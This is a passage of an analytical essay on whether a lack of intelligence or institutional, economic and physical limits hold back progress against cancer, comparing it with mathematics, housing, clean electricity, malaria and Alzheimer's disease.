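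Lenacapavir's American list price is over $28,000 a year. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027, with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. Governments still have to pay for clinics, staff and regular HIV tests.

Many of the best new cancer treatments require more from institutions. In CAR-T therapy, which Amodei lists as a major discovery, a hospital removes a patient's immune cells, a factory reprograms them to attack the cancer, and specialists return them to the patient and watch for dangerous reactions. The first two products cost $373,000 and $475,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that new medicines are generally put to use once they exist, but the HPV vaccine is much easier to give than CAR-T and still reaches only a third of girls. Several companies are now testing injections that reprogram immune cells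 inside the body. If these work, they could eliminate the separate factory run for each patient, which is the kind of advance Amodei's argument depends on. So far, the only results are from small early trials.

### Is the economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. They think extending human life past 120 will take technologies such as tissue regeneration and molecular repair of cells, which will need suppliers and factories that don't exist yet. They therefore expect AI to help medicine most by doing ordinary work across the economy, from engineering to construction.

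They think, for example, that no amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925. Its magnet needs liquid helium, and reliable helium plants and distribution networks came decades later. The scanner also needs sensitive radio electronics, which were primitive until the 1940s, and affordable computers, which arrived in the 1970s, to turn the signals into images. They also cite penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 but which had little practical use until wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible in the 1940s.

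Both examples show that medicine needs other industries, but not that the size of the economy was the main limit. Physicists first detected magnetic resonance in ordinary solids and liquids in the 1940s, and nobody published a way to make images from it until 1973, so in 1925 the idea was missing too. Hardly anyone tried to turn penicillin into a drug until a team at Oxford took it up in 1939 and cured infected mice the following year. American production then rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945 because the government made it a wartime priority.

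The argument applies better to delivering treatment than to research on cancers that relapse slowly. A richer country can buy more radiotherapy machines and train more surgeons, and broad automation might make both cheaper. A larger economy would pay for bigger trials, but it wouldn't make the relapses happen sooner. Barnett and colleagues also have a commercial interest in their conclusion, because their company sells tools for automating software engineering and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

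### Much smarter AI

Amodei imagines AI that is somewhat better than the best human scientists, and far faster and more numerous. Some people who expect AI to go well beyond human ability think this makes his forecast too cautious. They see no reason for progress to stop near the level of a Nobel Prize winner once AI can improve itself. They argue that if AI then did more thinking each year than humanity has ever done on any subject, nobody could be confident that today's limits would hold.

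Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but that this will matter less than one might think because other factors will limit what it can do. This is in tension with the rest of his case. If intelligence can get around those factors within a decade, a smarter AI should get around them sooner, and any that would still limit a much smarter AI should also limit the one he describes.

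In the comments under Teslo's essay at Asimov Press, a reader suggested that very capable AI might invent a substitute for trials, such as lab-grown organs, that gives answers 100 times faster, with 99% certainty that they carry over to people. Someone replied that the mathematician John von Neumann was no better at discovering drugs than a mediocre pharmaceutical scientist today. The reader pointed out that von Neumann helped to invent the digital computer, which has since contributed to many drugs.

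Von Neumann's intelligence helped change the methods of drug design, a field he never worked in, but the change was slow. He described the design of a modern computer in 1945. Dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug often cited as the first that chemists designed from a protein's structure with computers, reached patients about 50 years later. AI might shorten a similar gap a great deal, since much of that time went into building better computers.

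The 99% accuracy would also be hard to establish. A test that made no mistakes on 300 drugs could still have a true error rate of about 1%. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so waiting for 300 new successes would take about six years. Old trials could supply both successes and failures much faster, but only if the AI hadn't already read the results.

### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater output will bring greater progress. They report that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. When other researchers asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The share of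 prizewinning work published in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Each measure has flaws, and the fall in that share may only reflect a growing backlog of discoveries that deserve prizes.

One explanation Narayanan and Kapoor consider is that scientists can read only so much. When a field produces too many papers, researchers fall back on the famous ones and overlook new ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. AI would then add even more papers. It can also add errors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

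A study of 41 million papers by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues supports part of this. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that the career advantages are correlations, and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools first. The 5% narrowing is also small, and most of these papers used older, specialised software.

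The history of publishing is a serious problem for Amodei if he means that more researchers would bring proportionally more breakthroughs, because science has already added huge numbers of researchers without that result. It is a smaller problem if only exceptional scientists make the major discoveries and AI can match them. AI can also read every paper in a field, including the obscure ones, which human researchers can't. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the language models of July 2025, while the AI companies' promises concern very different systems.

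AlphaFold shows how far output can exceed progress. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year" (quoted by Blekhman). The figure is about right if a student would have needed five years for each of the 200 million predicted structures. But most of those structures matter little to any disease, so no one would have spent that time on them.

### Cleverness, consent and waiting

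AI is already speeding up paperwork. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the saving in November, soon after Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described work with six organisations that develop medicines. Even a reduction this large can save little calendar time. If document review takes 4 of the 30 weeks needed to prepare a trial, cutting it by 89% saves about three and a half weeks.

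Ingenuity could also make laboratory work faster and cheaper. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty explains that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because researchers have to wait for bacteria to grow. The usual species, *E. coli*, divides every 20 minutes at best, but one from a salt marsh in Georgia divides in under 10. Switching to faster bacteria could save a day or two per experiment. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years, to about 10 cents per letter, but has not fallen since 2020. A 3,000-letter gene therefore costs around $300, and McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop in price would be one of the best ways to speed up biology. Biology needs more data too, and an investor interviewed for Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* says he now favours companies with a new way to create data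 sets in neglected areas of the field.

Other limits yield only when people agree to change them. Amodei thinks the Covid vaccines arguably should have won approval in about two months. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and protection took another week or so to develop, so researchers would have had about a month to compare infections. To get a clear answer that quickly, they would probably have had to infect volunteers deliberately. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in such trials, but no country ran one in 2020. More intelligence could have improved the design, but governments would still have had to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Amodei himself says that a well-behaved AI wouldn't break laws or harm people to get around such limits, so making it smarter wouldn't remove them. (For cancer the option doesn't exist, since nobody could ethically give volunteers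 a tumour.)

New jurisdictions also depend on politics. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have completed only Phase I. A company sold an experimental gene therapy in Próspera, a self-governing zone in Honduras, but in 2024 the country's supreme court struck down the law that authorized the zone. AI could draft an excellent law for either place, but voters or judges could still reject it. Researchers also learn little from the sale of untested treatments unless someone compares the patients with similar people who weren't treated.

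Some waiting will remain no matter what people agree to. Amodei predicts that AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan, a claim that Marcus, in *F cancer*, calls "deluded". Amodei concedes in a footnote that even if scientists achieved this within 5 to 10 years, they might not yet know they had. Researchers would also have to wait to learn whether a drug prevents cancers 20 years later, unless they find an early measurement that reliably predicts those cancers.

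Researchers can do some of the waiting in advance, though, by storing samples for later instruments to analyze. UK Biobank, a British research project, froze blood from 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, before any machine could measure thousands of proteins in a small sample. In 2024, scientists at Oxford reported measurements from about 44,000 of the volunteers. They found 107 proteins linked to cancers diagnosed more than seven years after the volunteers gave blood. The scientists didn't have to wait for those cancers to develop, because the blood had been stored years earlier.

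Blood samples stored from people in prevention trials could help researchers find and check early signs that a treatment works, though stored blood can't show what a future drug would do. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, it will be able to use four years of results from a trial that starts now. A trial that starts in 2030 would not have four years of results until 2034.

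## How other large problems compare with cancer

Javorsky's claim is about grand societal challenges in general, and cancer is her main example. For any complex problem, she wants people to ask whether a lack of intelligence is limiting progress and, if not, what is. Four narrower questions make this easier to answer. Does a working solution exist? How quickly and cheaply can people check a new one? Who has to agree to it or pay for it? How much physical work remains after that?

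### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without patients, permits or a factory. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that it carried a $1 million prize and went unsolved through more than 160 years of attempts.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found by working with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

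Other people confirmed the proof within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the process. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked the logic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, the Phase III trial of the melanoma vaccine took 37 months to produce its first result.

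In September OpenAI had solved another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate the 166-page paper into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate includes a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. Even if the right multiple is 2, the job would have taken one person more than six years.

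These results also drew on earlier human work. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes a rival effort on the same problem by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. The Riemann proof relies on Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics that volunteers have been building since 2017. But mathematicians needed an argument to prove the Riemann hypothesis, not a new measurement or an official's approval, and more intelligence supplied that argument.

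They still lack an explanation. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The lack of an explanation hardly matters for some purposes, because mathematicians had already shown that many other results hold if the hypothesis is true, and those results are now proved too. But to use the new ideas on other problems, somebody will have to find them among the 17 million lines.

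In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, from late 2025, Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, guessed that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up 90% of what limits pure mathematics. By Amdahl's law, that allows at most a tenfold speed-up. He guessed 30% for commercial aviation, which allows at most a 1.4-fold speed-up, because companies still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. Nobody has measured these percentages, but the contrast fits Benjamin Jones's view that AI will help most where nearly all the work is thinking.

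Duraisamy also points out that AI learns best where success is clear and easy to recognise. Developers can use quick checks both to train a system and to test its answers. Materials science has only part of this advantage, because software can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but laboratories still have to make a material to find out whether the prediction is right. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues expect faster progress in fields where computers can check the results.

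### Housing in expensive cities

Teslo compares clinical trials to London's housing shortage, which persists although people have known for centuries how to build homes. London aims for 88,000 new homes a year. Builders started 4,170 in the 2024–25 financial year, less than 5% of the target, while the population grew by about 100,000, according to The Real Deal's *London's housing crisis collides with planning system frozen in time* (2026).

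The American evidence is more precise because it compares places with the same building technology. Ward and Schlake (2025), in *The High Cost of Producing Multifamily Housing in California*, studied more than 100 completed apartment projects for the research organisation RAND and found that privately funded apartments cost 2.3 times as much per square foot to produce in California as in Texas. RAND's *Why Is It So Expensive to Build Affordable Homes in California?* (2025) puts the average cost at about $430,000 per apartment in California and $150,000 in Texas.

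A California project also took 48.9 months from start to finish, Multifamily Dive reported, including 27.9 months before construction began. A Texas project took about 27 months in total. Even if construction took no time in California, an apartment building there would still take slightly longer to finish than one in Texas.

Texas requires local authorities to accept or reject a housing proposal within 30 days, and a proposal that gets no answer counts as approved. Ward and Schlake want California to copy this. If the rule closed the whole 15-month gap in the time before construction, a California building would take about 34 months instead of 49. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since developers also use those months to design the building and raise money. A single developer supplied the study's data on private apartments, and the sample contains only finished buildings, so it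 leaves out every project that officials or neighbours stopped.

Planning permission isn't the only limit on housebuilding. Large builders have begun to leave London over planning objections, according to Armstrong (2026), in *Housebuilders pull out of London over Labour planning 'nightmare'*. But the former housing minister Barwell (2026), in *These are the two things holding back housebuilding*, blames weak consumer confidence and schemes that would lose money. Across Britain, registrations of new homes fell by 13% in a year, which Koopman (2026), in *Healey pledges £1bn for social housing as housebuilding slump threatens Labour target*, attributes to buyers' stretched finances and rising construction costs. More intelligence could help by providing robots or cheaper methods that make some of the loss-making schemes worth building.

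AI might help much less with getting planning permission. It can prepare an application, but opponents can use it too. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. An idea that changes what neighbours stand to lose would help more. In 1998 Houston cut the minimum plot size for a house in its inner area from 5,000 square feet to 1,400, and let residents of individual blocks petition to keep larger plots. The residents most opposed to change could protect their own streets instead of fighting the whole reform, and builders have since put up tens of thousands of townhouses. Designing the reform took some ingenuity, but the city council still had to vote for it.

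Teslo's comparison also makes reform of drug trials look more promising than it is. California could adopt Texan rules next year and see results soon afterwards, but no reform could eliminate all of the time a trial takes.

### Clean electricity

Forty years ago, solar power mainly lacked better technology. In 1976 a solar panel cost more than $100 per watt in 2019 dollars, and by 2019 it cost about 40 cents. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by more than 90% between 2010 and 2024, according to the research company BloombergNEF.

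Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT studied why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research contributed most overall, but savings from larger factories became almost as important after 2001. Panel prices have fallen by about 20% each time total installed capacity doubled, so the decline depended on people buying panels while they were still expensive. German households paid for much of this early buying through their electricity bills. A brilliant engineer in 1980 could have skipped some of the intermediate designs, but would still have needed customers for the factory's panels.

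Today a solar developer in the United States can buy cheap panels but then wait years to connect them to the grid. The developer applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the new plant would overload any lines and who should pay for upgrades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical project completed in 2023 had spent nearly five years between application and operation, compared with less than two in 2008. At the end of 2024, the queue held almost 2,300 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage, well over the capacity of all the country's power plants combined. Developers eventually withdraw most applications. Many file several to see which does best, and this makes the queue longer for everyone.

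Texas is faster here too. Its grid operator connects a plant once the local lines can take it, and the owner accepts that the plant may have to cut output when lines further away are full. Most other American operators first want upgrades to the wider grid studied and assigned to someone. In April 2025 the British regulator approved a rule that lets projects that are ready to build move ahead of those that are not, and neither this rule nor the Texas one requires new technology.

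Building new transmission lines is even harder. Developers proposed SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began construction in 2023. They had to negotiate with federal agencies, two states, the military and landowners. Tribes and conservation groups also challenged the route in court.

AI can shorten the engineering studies, and in 2025 Google began working on this with PJM, the largest American grid operator. Software can also find spare capacity on existing lines by adjusting their limits to the weather. But projects still need equipment, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting about 128 weeks for a large transformer. Research remains valuable because nobody has a cheap way to store electricity for a windless week in winter. For most of the electricity that rich countries use, though, slow construction and permitting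 now limit progress more than a lack of new technology does.

### Malaria

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children, although effective nets, drugs and vaccines exist. Samir Bhatt and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, about two-thirds of them through insecticide-treated nets that cost a few dollars each. WHO puts world spending on malaria in 2024 at $3.9 billion, against a target of $9.3 billion. Wars also interrupt campaigns and drive people away from clinics. So far, malaria looks similar to HPV vaccination, where the main failure is in delivery.

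But these tools become less effective as mosquitoes and parasites develop resistance, so researchers have to keep producing replacements. Mosquitoes in most African countries now survive the insecticide traditionally used on nets, and parasites in several East African countries have become partly resistant to artemisinin, the basis of the standard treatment. In a Tanzanian trial, nets with a second insecticide reduced malaria in children by 44% over two years compared with older nets. In November 2025 Narasimhan's company, Novartis, reported that a new type of malaria drug had cured 97.4% of patients in a Phase III trial.

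The vaccines are useful but imperfect. Scientists at a drug company and the US Army created the first, RTS,S, in 1987, and WHO recommended it for wide use in 2021. Rules and caution took up several of those years. The Phase III trial ended in 2014, but WHO then asked for a pilot programme, which began only in 2019. In the pilot areas the vaccine reduced deaths among young children by 13%. Children need four doses, and protection fades between them. Nobody knows how to make a single-dose vaccine that lasts for life, which would save many more children and put less strain on clinics.

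A more radical idea is a gene drive, an inherited change that spreads through wild mosquitoes and could suppress the species that carry malaria. It would need no clinics or cooperation from patients, which makes it a good example of what Amodei means by routing around a limit. But governments would still have to allow it. In August 2025 Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, the best-known project in the field, days after the group released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive.

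Polio is closer to a pure delivery problem. Vaccination reduced wild polio from an estimated 350,000 cases in 1988 to 12 in 2023, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but there were 99 cases in 2024. Vaccinators there face armed attacks, bans on door-to-door visits and families who distrust them. But researchers also had to redesign one of the oral vaccines, because its weakened virus can occasionally regain strength and cause outbreaks where few children are immune.

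### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease is the hardest of these cases for Javorsky's argument because nobody has a treatment that stops it. Jeffrey Cummings and his colleagues counted 244 compounds in trials between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved only one, which treats symptoms but not the disease itself. The leading theory since the early 1990s has been that clumps of a protein called amyloid start the damage. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of almost 1,800 people. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Amyloid evidently contributes to the disease, but removing it after symptoms appear slows decline only a little.

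Some of the ignorance comes from institutions. In her summary, Javorsky refers to an "amyloid mafia", a name critics often use for the senior scientists who they say kept money and journal space from rival theories. If the critics are right, funders misjudged those theories much as they misjudged Karikó's work on mRNA.

A recent study of shingles vaccination and dementia shows how far reasoning from existing data can go. Wales introduced a shingles vaccine in 2013 and offered it only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. Pascal Geldsetzer of Stanford University and his colleagues recognised this as a natural experiment, since people born a week apart on either side of that date differed in almost nothing except their access to the vaccine. In 2025 they reported, using existing health records, that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. An AI that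 searched every health system's records for similar natural experiments might find many more.

Health records had also suggested that people who took semaglutide and similar drugs developed dementia less often. Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide pills in about 3,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease, and announced in November 2025 that the drug had not slowed their decline, although it had improved some biological markers of the disease. The drug might still prevent Alzheimer's in healthy people, but researchers would have to follow participants for many years to find out, because amyloid starts to build up a decade or two before symptoms.

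In *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei called Alzheimer's exactly the type of problem that better measurement tools could solve. He may be right, because doctors can rarely take samples from a living brain and ordinary mice don't get the disease. Blood tests that detect it early have recently become good enough for clinics, which should make it easier to find volunteers for trials. Even so, intelligence would be only one of several things needed to collect the missing knowledge.

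### The answers side by side

| Problem | Does a working solution exist? | How quickly can people check a new one? | Who must agree or pay? | What physical work remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, since November 2026 | About a day, by computer | Almost nobody | None |
| Housing in expensive cities | Yes | Quickly, since most methods are old | Planners, neighbours, lenders, buyers | Building the homes |
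| Clean electricity | For most uses | Months to years | Grid operators, regulators, landowners | Lines, transformers and power plants |
| Malaria | Partly, and resistance erodes it | One to several years | Donors, governments, families | Delivering nets, drugs and vaccines year after year |
| Alzheimer's disease | No | 18 months or more, and much longer for prevention | Research funders, regulators, insurers | Brain measurements, long trials, then treatment |
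| Cancer | For some cancers | Months in advanced disease, often years in early disease | Companies, regulators, insurers, patients | Trials, screening, surgery and drug delivery |

Javorsky's unqualified statement that grand challenges are "not intelligence-limited" is false. She could reply that the Riemann hypothesis is not a societal challenge. But limiting the statement to societal challenges selects problems that depend at least partly on institutions or money, because any problem that involves millions of people will involve somebody who has to agree or pay. And she still can't exclude Alzheimer's disease, for which no reform of institutions would give doctors a cure to prescribe.

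Her more careful claim, that such challenges are "rarely" limited by intelligence, fits these problems better. It fits housing very well and electricity fairly well. It is about half right for malaria, since full funding would save a great many lives now but resistance would eventually undo some of the gain. The five problems were picked because they differ, so they aren't evidence of how common each kind is. The comparison would favour her if it included more public-health campaigns and Amodei if it included more untreatable diseases.

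Antibiotics would strengthen her case. She cites halicin, which AI identified as an antibiotic in 2020, and blames the market for the fact that patients still can't get it. Halicin alone is weak evidence, since most promising compounds fail anyway. The company Achaogen is a better example. It won US approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve and so buy very few.

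The usual lists of grand challenges are also biased in her favour, because people stop calling a problem a challenge once an idea solves it. Type 1 diabetes killed most children who had it within a year or two until researchers in Toronto learned to extract insulin in 1921, and companies were selling it by 1923. Scurvy has dropped off the lists too. The problems that stay listed for decades after a solution appears are those held up by something other than a missing idea. So "rarely" may describe today's unsolved problems quite well but be a poor guide to how people solved earlier ones.

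The main limit on a problem can also change over time. Permits were not the main limit on solar power in 1980, but it is roughly right to say they are now, because the research succeeded. Obesity is the opposite case, because a discovery led to drugs that achieved what hundreds of policies had not. An answer to the four questions therefore applies to a particular year, and a forecast for the next decade has to estimate how the answers will change.

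Cancer doesn't fit on one row because it is many diseases. Cervical cancer, like polio, has an excellent vaccine that too few people receive. Pancreatic cancer and glioblastoma are more like Alzheimer's disease, and better ideas would help most with these cancers. No cancer resembles the Riemann hypothesis, because even a perfect treatment has to be tested in patients. Better science could make testing harder. Tomašev and colleagues point out that as AI fits treatments to ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.
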